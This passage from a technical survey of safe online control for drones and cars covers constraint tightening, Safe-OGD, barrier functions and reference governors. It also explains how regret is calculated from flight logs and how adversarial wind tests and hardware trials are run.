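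The supervisor must also be available at every step and answer before the controller acts. If a driver takes two seconds to look up and respond, a car moving at 14 m/s travels 28 m before it gets an answer. A car could slow down while it waits, and a drone could hover, but the theorem assumes that answers are immediate. An engineer would have to show separately that waiting is safe, which it may not be for a car on ice or a drone with a failing battery.

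## Keeping within hard limits while learning

A drone flying down a corridor must not touch the walls at any step. This is a hard constraint, which applies to each step separately. Low regret can't ensure that the drone meets it, because thousands of good steps can outweigh one collision. Safe online control therefore restricts the commands or policies the controller may choose from, then keeps regret low within that restriction.

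### A corridor with one metre on each side

Suppose the drone's drift from the centre line, x(t) in metres, follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the command u(t) can move the drone by up to 0.5 m in one step and the gust w(t) can push it by up to 0.3 m. The walls allow a drift of up to 1.0 m.

The controller has no measurement of the gust when it chooses u(t), so it has to keep the predicted position, 0.9x(t) + u(t), within 0.7 m of the centre. The worst gust then takes the drone at most 1.0 m from the centre. In this method, called *constraint tightening*, the engineer subtracts the largest possible effect of the disturbance from the limit and has the planner use the smaller limit.

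The rule is only useful if the controller can always obey it. From 1.0 m, the drone would drift back to 0.9 m without a command, so it needs a command of −0.2 m to aim for 0.7 m, which it can carry out. A weaker drone, limited to 0.1 m per step, could only aim for 0.8 m, and a gust could push it to 1.1 m. Control engineers call a scheme *recursively feasible* if obeying the constraints now always leaves the controller a permitted command later.

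A planner that looks several steps ahead needs a larger allowance. If it fixes its commands in advance, the possible error is 0.3 m after one step, 0.57 m after two, 0.81 m after three and 1.03 m after four, which exceeds the whole corridor. Feedback on the error limits this growth. With a gain of 0.54, the error never exceeds 0.47 m, leaving 0.53 m for the planner. A gain of 0.9 keeps the error to 0.3 m and leaves the full 0.7 m, but the feedback can use 0.27 m of the 0.5 m command.

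### Learning only among safe policies

The standard algorithm has a projection step, which keeps its weights within an allowed range. Li, Das and Li (2020), in *Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints*, narrow that range until every policy in it is safe in any wind within the assumed bound. Affine constraints are limits with flat boundaries, such as two parallel walls or a maximum thrust. The method requires knowing the dynamics matrices A and B and the disturbance bound in advance, and it assumes the vehicle starts at the origin.

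Checking every possible wind is easy for a disturbance-action policy. The state is a weighted sum of past disturbances, so the worst wind pushes at full strength in whichever direction each weight makes harmful. For the policy u(t) = −0.54x(t) + M w(t−1), the largest drift is

0.3 × (1 + |0.36 + M| / 0.64).

This stays within 1.0 m if M lies between −1.85 and 1.13. The same calculation for the command limit narrows the range to between −0.78 and 1.03.

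Weights that are safe when held constant can be unsafe when they change. For example, with a gain of 0.54 and no command limit, the disturbance weights (1.94, −0.83, 0) and (−0.36, 2.3, −0.83) each keep the drone within 0.99 m. If the controller switches from the first set to the second mid-flight, its responses to earlier gusts overlap, and the drone can reach 1.49 m.

Li and colleagues therefore tighten the limits by a further buffer. It covers the effect of changing weights, which is proportional to the gradient descent step size, and the small effect of disturbances too old for the controller's memory. With a step size of about 1/√T, the buffer also shrinks like 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The buffer excludes policies that come too close to the limits, which adds a loss of about 1/√T per step, or about √T in total, so the regret still grows only like √T.

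This requires at least one linear policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin. In the corridor, a gain of 0.9 leaves 0.7 m of space and 0.23 m of command unused. The constants are again large. For a drone with twelve state variables, four inputs and an upper and lower limit on each, the numbers of variables and constraints alone contribute a factor of about 78,000 in front of √T.

Jiang, Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025), in *Online Nonstochastic Control with Convex Safety Constraints*, extend the method to any convex limits, such as a circular flying area, and their bound doesn't grow with the number of constraints. With the older method, an engineer would have to replace the circle with a polygon. An octagon inside a circle of 1 m radius reaches only 0.92 m from the centre at the middle of each side. The amount by which a curved limit must be tightened also depends on direction.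 If a gust can push the drone 0.3 m along each of two axes, it can push it 0.42 m diagonally, which leaves the planner only 0.58 m in that direction.

Both methods need an exact model. *Safe Online Nonstochastic Control from Data* drops that requirement and designs the constraints from one recorded trajectory of the disturbed system.

### Checking only the next step

These methods exclude any policy that could break a limit at some point in the flight. They exclude a gain of 0.1 because a steady wind of 0.3 m would push the drone to 1.5 m from the centre. But if the drone is 0.5 m from the centre, using that gain for one step takes it no further than 0.7 m.

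Zhou and Tzoumas (2023), in *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems*, use this freedom in an algorithm called Safe-OGD (safe online gradient descent). At each step, it works out which feedback gains would keep the next state safe under the worst gust. It then takes a gradient step to reduce the loss and projects the resulting gain onto that safe set. With the drone at 0.5 m, the set contains the gain of 0.1. At 1.0 m, the smallest safe gain is 0.2, so the projection raises the gain to 0.2. The limits may change during the flight, provided the controller knows them one step ahead.

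However, a command that is safe for one step can lead to a position with no safe command. If the drone is at 1.0 m, a full command of −0.5 m should bring it to 0.4 m, but a gust can leave it at 0.7 m. If the corridor narrows to 0.6 m at that point, the drone can't avoid the risk of a collision. Zhou and Tzoumas assume that the safe set is never empty, an assumption that Jiang and colleagues call potentially impractical.

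An appendix describes a standard remedy from predictive control. The controller plans several steps ahead, and each plan must end in a smaller region where a known baseline controller is safe. The controller can then always stay safe by finishing its last safe plan and switching to the baseline controller.

The regret of Safe-OGD is of order √T (1 + C + S), where C is the total distance the benchmark's gains move during the flight and S adds up how far changes in the safe set shift the projected gain. S can be positive even in a straight corridor, because the safe set depends on the drone's position. If the learner's gain always lies well inside the set, S is zero. If the drone keeps reaching its limits, S can grow linearly with T, which makes the bound too weak to be useful. Zhou and Tzoumas argue that consecutive safe sets differ little at high control rates. That helps when T is large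 because the controller runs fast, but not when T is large because the flight is long.

In 500-step simulations of a hovering quadrotor with six types of random disturbance, Safe-OGD and constrained versions of random-noise control and H-infinity control all kept within the limits.

| Controller | Average total loss | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-OGD | 143 | 0.15 s |
| Random-noise control, 5 steps ahead | 301 | 0.60 s |
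| Random-noise control, 10 steps ahead | 94 | 1.4 s |
| H-infinity control, 5 steps ahead | 293 | 1.4 s |
| H-infinity control, 10 steps ahead | 56 | 17 s |

Planning ten steps ahead gave a much lower loss than learning. If the computing times cover the whole 50-second flight, even the slowest controller could have run in real time. Safe-OGD would be a better choice for a small onboard computer or a faster control loop.

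Zhou, Song and Tzoumas (2023), in *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Control-Affine Systems*, adapt the algorithm to vehicles whose dynamics are nonlinear in the state but linear in the command. It now learns the commands directly and enforces the limits with a *control barrier function*. This is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must ensure that

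h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x(t)),

where α lies between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to the nearest wall and α = 0.5, the drone may use up at most half of the remaining distance in one step. At 0.4 m from the wall, it has to stay at least 0.2 m away even after the worst gust, so it may aim no further than 0.5 m from the centre. With α = 1, it could aim for 0.7 m.

The theorem assumes that a safe command exists in every state within the limits. Zhou and colleagues consider this reasonable for a slow robot with strong enough controls. A drone approaching a wall at 4 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 2 m to stop, so the constraint has to include speed as well as position. In simulated flights through an unknown cluttered area, their controller stayed safe throughout, but a standard tracking controller and a robust predictive controller did not.

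### Limits that arrive too late

Sometimes the controller learns of a constraint only after it has acted, for example when someone steps into the corridor. No algorithm can then rule out every violation. Liu, Yang and Ying (2023), in *Online Nonstochastic Control with Adversarial and Static Constraints*, instead bound the total violation for any convex constraints and measure it in two ways.

Suppose the violation at each step is the drift minus 1 m, and a drone spends nine steps at 0.5 m and one at 3 m. The *soft* total is −2.5 m, because the nine safe steps offset the unsafe one. The *hard* total counts only the unsafe step and comes to 2 m. The drone meets its constraint by the soft measure, even though it flew 2 m past the wall. Liu and colleagues suggest the soft measure for delays in cloud computing and the hard one for a drone's power limit. Avoiding a wall also requires the hard measure.

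The algorithm for soft totals keeps a running score of past violations. The higher the score, the more the next update favours meeting the constraint over reducing the loss. Its regret grows like √T, and the soft total stays below a constant. The algorithm for hard totals has regret and violation of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this bound allows 464 m of violation over 10,000 steps, or 4.6 cm per step on average. For strongly convex losses, a third algorithm reduces both rates to √T.

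The same algorithms also handle fixed limits, but they generally make the violation at each step small without eliminating it. With the algorithm for hard totals, the violation is of order T^(−1/3), which is again about 4.6 cm for 10,000 steps. A small violation might be acceptable for a motor's temperature limit but not for the distance to a wall. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* proves that, in online learning problems without vehicle dynamics, zero violation is possible if the constraints change only slightly from one round to the next.

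### Moving the target or planning the response

A *reference governor* separates learning from safety. In Nonhoff, Al Torshan and Müller (2024), *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization*, gradient descent proposes a target for the vehicle. The governor moves the current target as far towards the proposed one as it can, provided that holding the new target forever would be safe in any allowed wind. A fixed feedback law then steers the vehicle towards the new target.

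Suppose the corridor drone, with a gain of 0.54, is holding its position at −0.5 m, and the learner sets a new target of +0.5 m. Going there directly would need a first command of 0.59 m, which exceeds the drone's limit. The governor therefore moves the target to 0.36 m and applies the rest of the change at the next step. If no change is safe, it keeps the old target, which is always permitted as long as the disturbances stay within their bound.

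The benchmark is the best steady state for each loss function, within tightened limits and in still air. The regret is at most

c₀ + c₁ × (total movement of the best steady state) + c₂ × Σ‖w(t)‖.

The last term grows with the total size of the disturbances. If gusts average 0.1 m per step, the term reaches 1,000c₂ after 10,000 steps, so the bound isn't sublinear in persistent wind. Nonhoff and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since gusts push the vehicle away from its steady state. In calm air with a fixed target, the regret stays below a constant.

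In a simulation, a robot followed a moving reference point using slightly inaccurate position and velocity readings. When the point sped up, the governor held the target back, and the robot fell behind but stayed within its speed limit. Its highest speed along one axis was 0.97, against a limit of 1. The errors in the readings were the only disturbance, so the simulation did not test the method in wind.

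Regret-optimal control, introduced earlier as a design made before take-off, can also respect hard limits. Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2023), in *On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon*, repeat the design during flight. At each step, the controller plans how it will respond to all disturbances over the next few steps, minimizing worst-case regret while keeping within the limits in every wind the design allows for. It then applies the first command and plans again.

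Each plan must end in a region where an H-infinity controller would keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. In the corridor, the strip within 0.55 m of the centre meets this condition. With a gain of 0.9, the controller commands less than 0.5 m there, and the drone is within 0.3 m of the centre after the next gust. Requiring plans to end in this region makes the scheme recursively feasible and keeps the vehicle stable. The regret is at most a constant plus γ² times the energy of the disturbances, Σ‖w(t)‖², where the designer makes γ as small as possible.

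The table lists the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Limits | Violation | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Affine, fixed | None | Best linear gain that is safe in all allowed wind | √T |
| Jiang and colleagues | Convex, fixed | None | Same | √T |
| Zhou and Tzoumas | Convex, may change | None | Safe gains that may change, applied from the learner's own state | √T (1 + C + S) |
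| Zhou and colleagues | Convex, may change | None | Any safe commands, applied from the learner's own state | √T (1 + C) if the safe set is fixed |
| Liu and colleagues, soft total | Convex, revealed late | Constant total, with credit | Best linear gain that met the limits on that flight | √T |
| Liu and colleagues, hard total | Convex, revealed late | T^(2/3) in total | Same | T^(2/3) |
| Nonhoff and colleagues | Convex, fixed | None | Best steady states within tightened limits | Grows with target movement and Σ‖w‖ |
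| Martin and colleagues | Convex, fixed | None | Clairvoyant controller without limits | Grows with Σ‖w‖² |

Both versions of Safe-OGD restart the benchmark from the learner's position at every step, so their regret does not count the lasting effect of earlier mistakes. The same is true of the regret for the damaged aircraft discussed earlier.

### Holding the benchmark to the same limits

Suppose the best place for the drone's camera is 1.3 m from the centre line, beyond the wall, and the loss at x metres is (x − 1.3)². The air is still, but the controller must allow for wind, so it holds the drone at 0.7 m, the furthest safe target, and incurs a loss of 0.36 per step. Its regret depends on the limits placed on the benchmark it is compared with.

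| Benchmark | Position | Loss per step | Controller's regret after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1.3 m | 0 | 360 |
| Within the walls on this flight | 1.0 m | 0.09 | 270 |
| Within the walls in any allowed wind | 0.7 m | 0.36 | 0 |

The first benchmark follows a path that passes through the wall. A controller could match it only by doing the same, so the regret of 360 measures how much the wall limits performance, not how well the controller learned.

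The second benchmark is fairer but still has an advantage, because it depends on knowing that no gust came. Liu and colleagues use a benchmark of this kind, which can include policies that a cautious engineer would reject. For example, if gusts of 0.3 m alternate in direction, a drone that starts at the centre never drifts more than 0.3 m from it, even with no control. A gain of zero therefore qualifies on that flight, although a steady wind of the same strength would carry the drone to 3 m. Li, Jiang and their colleagues use the third kind, which includes only policies that would be safe in any allowed wind.

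The clairvoyant controller that Martin and colleagues use as a benchmark has no safety constraints by default, though they note that their formulation can include them. Leaving them out has a mathematical advantage, since one clairvoyant controller is then best for every disturbance. But readers then can't tell how much of the regret comes from obeying safety constraints and how much comes from poor control.

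A benchmark with the same limits can make an overcautious design look good. If the engineer raises the assumed gust from 0.3 to 0.5 m, the controller and the third benchmark both move to 0.5 m. The loss rises from 0.36 to 0.64 per step, but the regret is still zero. The benchmark's own loss is therefore worth reporting next to the regret.

### When a gust exceeds the bound

Every zero-violation result above assumes that disturbances have a maximum size. Suppose that maximum is 0.3 m and the drone aims for 0.7 m, but a gust pushes it 0.5 m towards the wall. The drone would then hit the wall before reaching 1.2 m.

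If there is some space beyond the limit, whether a safe command still exists depends on how far the drone has gone. From 1.2 m, a command of −0.38 m aims for 0.7 m again, and the guarantee resumes if later gusts are within the bound. After a gust of 0.8 m, the drone is at 1.5 m, and even a full command only aims for 0.85 m, so no safe command exists. Safe-OGD then has an empty set to project onto and specifies no command. The engineer has to add a rule for this case, such as using the command that brings the drone closest to the permitted region.

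The reserve also depends on what the controller has learned. Gains of 0.2 and 0.9 are both safe for gusts up to 0.3 m. In a steady wind of 0.4 m, the drone drifts 0.4 m with a gain of 0.9 and 1.33 m with a gain of 0.2. If the loss penalises control effort heavily, the learner will tend towards the lower gain, which has no reserve.

A larger bound on gust size leaves the planner less room. If the gusts are normally distributed with a root-mean-square size of 0.1 m, about 27 in 10,000 exceed a bound of 0.3 m, which leaves the planner 0.7 m. About one in 1.7 million exceeds a bound of 0.5 m, which leaves 0.5 m. The bound can't be raised indefinitely, because the drone's commands are limited. In a steady wind of more than 0.6 m per step, no controller can hold this drone within 1 m of the centre.

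*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) assumes normally distributed disturbances instead of a maximum gust, and requires each constraint to hold with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. A and B are unknown, but the method needs an initial controller that already meets the constraints with room to spare. It estimates the model and finds a policy that would have a low loss under favourable assumptions. It then mixes this policy with the known safe one until the constraint holds for all models that fit the data. The regret grows like √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work on several state variables with absolute limits. The benchmark has to meet the same probabilistic constraints.

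A small probability of crossing a limit at each step adds up over a flight. If the gusts have a root-mean-square size of 0.3 m and the gain is 0.54, the chance of being more than 1 m to the right of the centre is just under 0.1% at each step. That meets the requirement for δ = 0.001, but over 10,000 steps the drone would be past the right-hand wall about nine times. When crossing the limit means a collision, δ has to be set for the length of the whole flight.

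An engineer can also add a monitor that compares each calculated disturbance with the bound and switches to a fallback controller when the disturbance is too large. This works whatever the cause. For example, if damage halves the effect of a 0.5 m command, the calculated disturbance is 0.25 m in still air, and a gust of 0.1 m in the same direction then takes the total past 0.3 m. But the monitor reacts one step late, since the controller can calculate a disturbance only after it has acted. Setting the alarm below the bound, at 0.2 m for example, would therefore be sensible, even though it would cause some false alarms. A constant error in the position reading would barely affect the calculated disturbances, so the engineer has to subtract the largest such error from the limit in advance.

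The fallback must tolerate stronger gusts than the controller it replaces. Returning to the centre with a gain of 0.9 is better than holding the last safe target, as the reference governor does, because that target is safe only while the old bound holds. Once there, the drone can withstand gusts of 0.55 m, compared with 0.3 m when it aims for 0.7 m. If the wind is stronger still, the drone has to leave the corridor or land while it can.

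Some safe-learning methods routinely hand control to a fallback policy. Li and colleagues describe work by Fisac and colleagues in which the learner may use unsafe policies inside a safe region, and a safe policy takes over at its edge. This gives the learner more freedom to explore, but each handover interrupts the policy whose regret the theorem bounds. If the fallback flies for F steps and loses at most c more per step than the benchmark, it adds at most cF to the regret. The √T rate therefore holds only if handovers become rarer as flights get longer.

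## Testing the controller in simulation, in flight and on the road

Before a trip, a regret bound gives an upper limit on the controller's regret, often a very loose one. After the trip, an engineer can calculate the actual regret from the log, the model and the loss. Engineers who flight-test learning controllers more often report tracking error, which is easier to measure but doesn't show how much better another policy would have done in the same wind.

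### Calculating regret from a log

The engineer first calculates the disturbances, as the controller does in flight. A nonlinear simulator can replace A and B, as in *A Regret Minimization Approach to Iterative Learning Control* (Agarwal, Hazan and colleagues, 2021). The engineer then replays the disturbances under candidate policies from the benchmark class, finds the policy with the lowest total loss, and subtracts that loss from the controller's total loss.

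For example, suppose the system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t) uses the policy u(t) = −0.9x(t) + M w(t−1), and the loss is x². The −0.9x(t) term cancels the old state, so the next state is w(t) + M w(t−1). The learning controller starts with M = 0 and adjusts it during the flight.

| Step | Logged disturbance | Learner's M | Learner's next state | Next state with M = −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
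| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Least squares gives −0.7 as the best fixed weight for this log. The squared states sum to 0.321 for the learner and 0.243 for the fixed weight, so the regret is 0.078.

With more weights and a quadratic loss, this is still a least-squares problem. If the benchmark class contains feedback gains, the total loss can have several minima, so trying a grid of gains is safer. For a clairvoyant controller with a quadratic loss, a formula gives the best commands without a search.

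On a short log, a large benchmark class can fit the noise. In independent gusts with a mean square of 1, a controller with a gain of 0.9 has an average loss of 1 per step, and no controller without foresight can do better on average. If the class has 20 disturbance weights, the best weights in hindsight will lower the total loss by about 20, which is 0.02 per step over 1,000 steps but 0.2 per step over 100. This reduction counts as policy regret, but on a short flight it is a poor measure of how well the controller learned.

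Regret can also be negative. In the earlier flight, with half steady wind and half random gusts, a learner that switched gains at the right moment would have a regret of about −160 after 1,000 steps against the best single gain. The benchmark matters as much in a test as in a theorem. In the simulations by Hebbar and Langbort, the same run would have more regret against the best fixed input than against the best disturbance-action policy.

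### What a wrong model does to the result

If the model is wrong, a replay still matches the controller's own run but may misjudge any other policy. Suppose an engineer fitted a car's model on ice, and the car is now on dry asphalt, where steering has twice the effect that the model assumes. The road slopes sideways and pushes the car by 1 unit per step. The controller uses a gain of 0.54, and the loss is x².

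| Gain | Loss per step in the replay | Loss per step on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | Grows without limit |

A gain of 1.0 ranks first in the replay, and the regret against it is 0.48 per step. On the real road, that gain would multiply each deviation by −1.1, so the car would swing further off its line at every step.

A second drive at a gain of 0.9 would hardly reveal the error, because the replayed and real losses differ by only 6%. A few small random steering commands would reveal it, since each would move the car twice as far as the model predicts. It therefore makes sense to check the model this way, at a safe speed, before calculating regret.

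Even with a perfect model, the result applies only to the conditions on that trip. For example, the crude switching rule from the first section would do well in a test in steady wind but badly in one with a single gust followed by ordinary turbulence.

### Searching for harmful wind

The most harmful wind depends on the controller. With gusts of size 1 and the loss x² + u², a controller with a gain of 0.54 does worst in a steady wind. With an overly strong gain of 1.5, the loss per step is only 1.27 in that wind but 20 in an alternating wind. A test programme with a fixed list of winds could easily miss the worst one.

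Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, let a learning algorithm choose the wind. It needs a model of the vehicle and the controller's commands, but no access to the controller's program. At each step it sets

w(t) = M₁u(t−1) + M₂u(t−2) + … + M_H u(t−H),

which is a disturbance-action policy with the roles of wind and command exchanged. The algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the controller's loss. One simple rule of this kind blows at full strength against the previous command. Against a gain of 0.54 it produces a steady wind, and against 1.5 an alternating one, which is the worst wind in each case.

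Like the obstacle-avoidance method, the generator combines a trust-region solver with follow-the-perturbed-leader. It has its own regret bound of order √T, where regret here is the extra loss that the best fixed set of weights would have caused.

This bound doesn't guarantee that the generator finds nearly the worst wind. The comparison keeps the controller's recorded commands fixed, although a real controller would have reacted to a different wind. The tests also rescaled each disturbance to a set size, a step the theorem doesn't include.

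In the first test, the generators attacked three controllers on 11 random linear systems, with 10 starting states each and 200 steps per run. The table gives the average loss they caused, scaled so that the most harmful generator for each controller scores 1.

| Wind | Random-noise controller | Learning controller of 2019 | H-infinity controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by the generator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
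| H-infinity worst case | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Learned by gradient steps | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Sine wave | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Gaussian noise and sine waves, two standard choices for testing, were far from the worst case. The gap between the generator and the H-infinity disturbance is small compared with the spread across runs.

Ghai and colleagues also attacked two drone autopilots in AirSim, a realistic flight simulator, where the wind could change at most four times a second. Against the simulator's built-in autopilot, the H-infinity wind did almost as much harm as the learned wind. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, largely compensated for the H-infinity wind, but the learned wind remained harmful.

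A search like this can prove that a controller is bad in some wind, but not that it is good in all winds. It also looks for high loss rather than high regret. A gain of 0.9 has the same loss in every wind with a mean square of 1, so a search for high loss can't tell these winds apart. But its regret against a gain of 0.54 is 1.11 per step in alternating wind, and it has none in steady wind. To test a regret bound, an engineer would need to change the generator's objective to the controller's loss minus the benchmark policy's loss. That is harder to compute, because the best benchmark policy changes with the wind.

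### Repeating one manoeuvre

If a drone flies the same manoeuvre many times, it can improve both its planned commands and its response to wind. Agarwal and colleagues' 2021 paper introduced *planning regret* for this case. The benchmark is the best single list of planned commands for all flights, combined with the best disturbance-action correction for each separate flight. For N flights of T steps, the average regret is at most of order

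1/√T + 1/√N.

With 1,000 steps per flight and 25 flights, these terms are 0.03 and 0.2, ignoring constants, so the main limit is the number of flights, which are expensive.

The experiments used a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and flew to a target at (1, 1). Wind pushed it away from the starting point with a force that grew with distance, but the planning model did not include wind. The new method reached a near-optimal loss in fewer flights than standard iterative learning control, which corrects the plan after each flight but has no learned response during the flight. The advantage generally grew with the error in the model.

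The tested code has no regret bound because the theorem covers only vehicles with linear dynamics and the code replaced the gradient step on the plan with a different update. Replaying the log would also give a wrong estimate of performance on a shorter path through this wind field, because the vehicle would have met different forces there.

### Real drones and algorithms with a bound

In *Predictive Linear Online Tracking for Unknown Targets*, Tsiamis, Karapetyan and colleagues (2024) described their work as one of the first uses of online nonstochastic control with guarantees on a real quadrotor. They cited only two notable earlier hardware demonstrations in the field, including the quadruped obstacle test.

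The drone, a palm-sized Crazyflie, follows a target whose path it doesn't know in advance. If the target circles the origin at constant speed, its next position is 2cos(θ) times the current one minus the previous one, where θ is the angle it covers per step. The controller learns coefficients like these from the target's past positions, giving recent data more weight. It then predicts the next W positions and uses them to plan its commands.

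The controller keeps a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead. Applying a one-step predictor repeatedly would be simpler, but its errors would compound. If the one-step predictor overestimates a per-step factor of 1 as 1.05, the prediction ten steps ahead is 63% too large.

The dynamic regret against a clairvoyant controller is at most of order √(TV), where V is the total change in the target's coefficients. If the target switches once from a circle to a straight line, V stays constant and the bound grows like √T. If the coefficients keep changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. The theorem assumes that the drone has known linear dynamics and that there is no wind, so it applies only approximately to real flights. In simulation, Tsiamis and colleagues computed the regret and used the regret analysis to choose the controller's settings.

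In *Simultaneous System Identification and Model Predictive Control with No Dynamic Regret*, Zhou and Tzoumas tested the controller on a 0.68 kg quadrotor that flew a circle 1 m across at up to 0.8 m/s. In one test, half the circle passed 7 cm above a foam mat, so the ground effect switched on and off. In another, a fan produced wind of 2.0 to 5.4 m/s, depending on the drone's distance from it. A third test combined the mat and the fan. Each test had five flights.

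The learning controller's average position error was up to 75% lower than that of a predictive controller that ignored the disturbances, and up to 60% lower than that of one that estimated the current disturbance but did not predict how it would change. With the uncorrected controller, the drone crashed in the combined test, partly because the falling battery voltage reduced its thrust. The learning controller compensated for the falling voltage and used the same settings throughout.

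Zhou and Tzoumas reported tracking error but did not report regret. The flights are good evidence that the controller works in these conditions, but they don't test its T^(3/4) regret bound, and the bound's assumptions may not hold for the loss Zhou and Tzoumas used.

### Tuning an existing autopilot

*Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (Preiss, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the gains of an ordinary quadrotor controller during flight. It uses the gradient routine that Lin and colleagues introduced, but with an approximate model supplied in advance.

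The routine keeps a running estimate y(t) of how the current state depends on the gain. In the small system with gain k, this estimate follows

y(t+1) = (0.9 − k) y(t) − x(t).

If the loss is x², the routine changes the gain in proportion to −2x(t)y(t). Suppose the drone is at 1 with k = 0.54 and y = 0, and the wind is 0.2. At the next step, the drone is at 0.56 and y is −1, so a slightly higher gain would have left the drone closer to its target, and the routine raises the gain. Each update takes the same small amount of computing, however long the flight has lasted.

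The main competitor, DiffTune, divides the flight into artificial episodes and treats each episode's starting state as given, so the episode length matters a lot. With one-step episodes and the loss x² + u², such a method would drive the small system's gain to zero, because the control effort adds to the loss immediately and its benefit appears only in the next episode. Very long episodes delay the updates.

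On a real quadrotor that started with poor gains, the new routine did best overall. DiffTune came close when its episode length was well chosen but did much worse otherwise, and a model-free method did worse still. The routine also did better than expert-tuned gains in strong, changing wind and with a heavy payload that the model didn't include.

The only guarantee for a vehicle like this is a bound on local regret, which requires the effect of the controlled vehicle's starting state to fade quickly for every gain the routine may use. Preiss and colleagues describe this condition as conservative and potentially hard to verify, so they consider experiments important.

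### Policies trained before take-off

For Neural-Fly (2022), a team led from the California Institute of Technology trained a neural network on recorded flight data. The drone then adjusted only the last layer's weights as it flew in a wind tunnel. The paper's guarantee applied to the tracking error, not regret.

In *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026) train a policy without flight data, using randomly generated disturbances in simulation. Training takes 50 seconds on one graphics card. In flight, the drone fits a sum of wave-shaped functions to the disturbances and passes the fitted numbers to the policy, whose weights stay fixed.

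They flew a Crazyflie over the edge of a box, in wind that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s, and with a 6 g payload (a fifth of the drone's mass) that could swing on a string. The table gives the average position error in centimetres.

| Controller | Ground effect | Wind | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive control, estimated disturbance | 9.7 | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| Predictive control, learned disturbance function | 8.3 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
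| Older trained policy, estimated disturbance | 7.1 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| Older trained policy, neural estimator | 8.6 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| New policy without updates in flight | 14.4 | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| New policy | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

The paper's reported improvement of up to 30% on hardware is relative to the weakest competitor. Against the best competitor in each condition, the improvement is 10% over the box, 6% in wind and 7% with the payload. These gains are modest but useful for such a short training time.

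Learning during flight helped most with the ground effect and the payload, where it more than halved the error. In wind it reduced the error by 18%. The wind was only a light breeze by outdoor standards, although a breeze pushes a 30 g drone around more than a large one.

The method has no regret bound. It adjusts the width of the wave-shaped functions as well as their weights, and the prediction error isn't convex in the width. It also has no formal stability guarantee.

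### When learning makes the flight worse

The same comparison with learning switched off reveals a problem in the simulations by Tan and Tzoumas. They used the policy from the previous test in four kinds of wind that included short, strong pulses, with ten 10-second flights in each. The table gives the average position error in metres.

| Disturbance | No learning | Constant step size | Adaptive step size |
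|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting increase with one pulse | 1.81 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Six pulses, otherwise calm | 0.052 | 0.162 | 0.006 |
| Sine wave with one pulse | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Slow rise and fall with one pulse | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

In two of the four cases, learning with a constant step size was worse than no learning. In the calm case with six pulses, it tripled the error, because the controller kept compensating for each pulse after it had passed. The adaptive version, described in the section on modelling, largely avoids this.

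Neither version has a regret bound for control, but such a bound wouldn't have ruled out the failure. Sublinear regret allows a learner to do worse than a fixed policy for a while, and a 10-second flight could fall entirely within that period.

### Tests on the ground

Preiss and colleagues also tested their gain-tuning routine on a one-sixth-scale off-road car with ordinary front-wheel steering. They report an improvement similar to the one on the quadrotor. The guarantee again covers only local regret.

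A small car can reproduce some of the physics of a large one. In the earlier example, a car took a bend of 50 m radius at 14 m/s. At one-sixth scale, the bend has a radius of 8.3 m, and the model needs the same grip at 5.7 m/s. But events happen faster at this scale. The model crosses a scaled-down patch of ice in 0.8 seconds instead of 2, so at the same control rate the learner has 8 control steps instead of 20. Tyres and suspension also don't scale neatly.

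The studies of racing cars and changing friction described in the modelling section were done in simulation. It isn't clear whether anyone has tested a full-size road car against a regret bound, so claims about such cars should for now rest on other evidence.

A road surface on a test track is much easier to repeat than a gust in the open air. An engineer could drive each benchmark policy on the same wet or icy bend and take the lowest average loss, without replaying anything in a model. The three entry speeds in the earlier example would need three sets of drives. These drives would avoid the error in the table of replayed gains and account for how the disturbance on ice depends on the command. Engineers would still need to check the surface between drives, since tyres polish ice and spread water.

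### A test plan

It is sensible to test the controller first in simulation with a disturbance generator, then in a netted hall or on a closed track, and then outdoors in increasing wind or with decreasing grip. The tests should cover known failures.

| Condition | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Steady wind that reverses | Learning too slowly, or overshooting |
| One strong gust, then ordinary turbulence | Never returning to the old setting |
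| Short pulses in calm air | Compensating for events that have passed |
| Wind that gets stronger in stages | A step size that works only in light wind |
| Payload picked up and released | A slow response to a change in the vehicle |
| Dry road, ice, dry road | A gain learned on ice that is unstable on asphalt |

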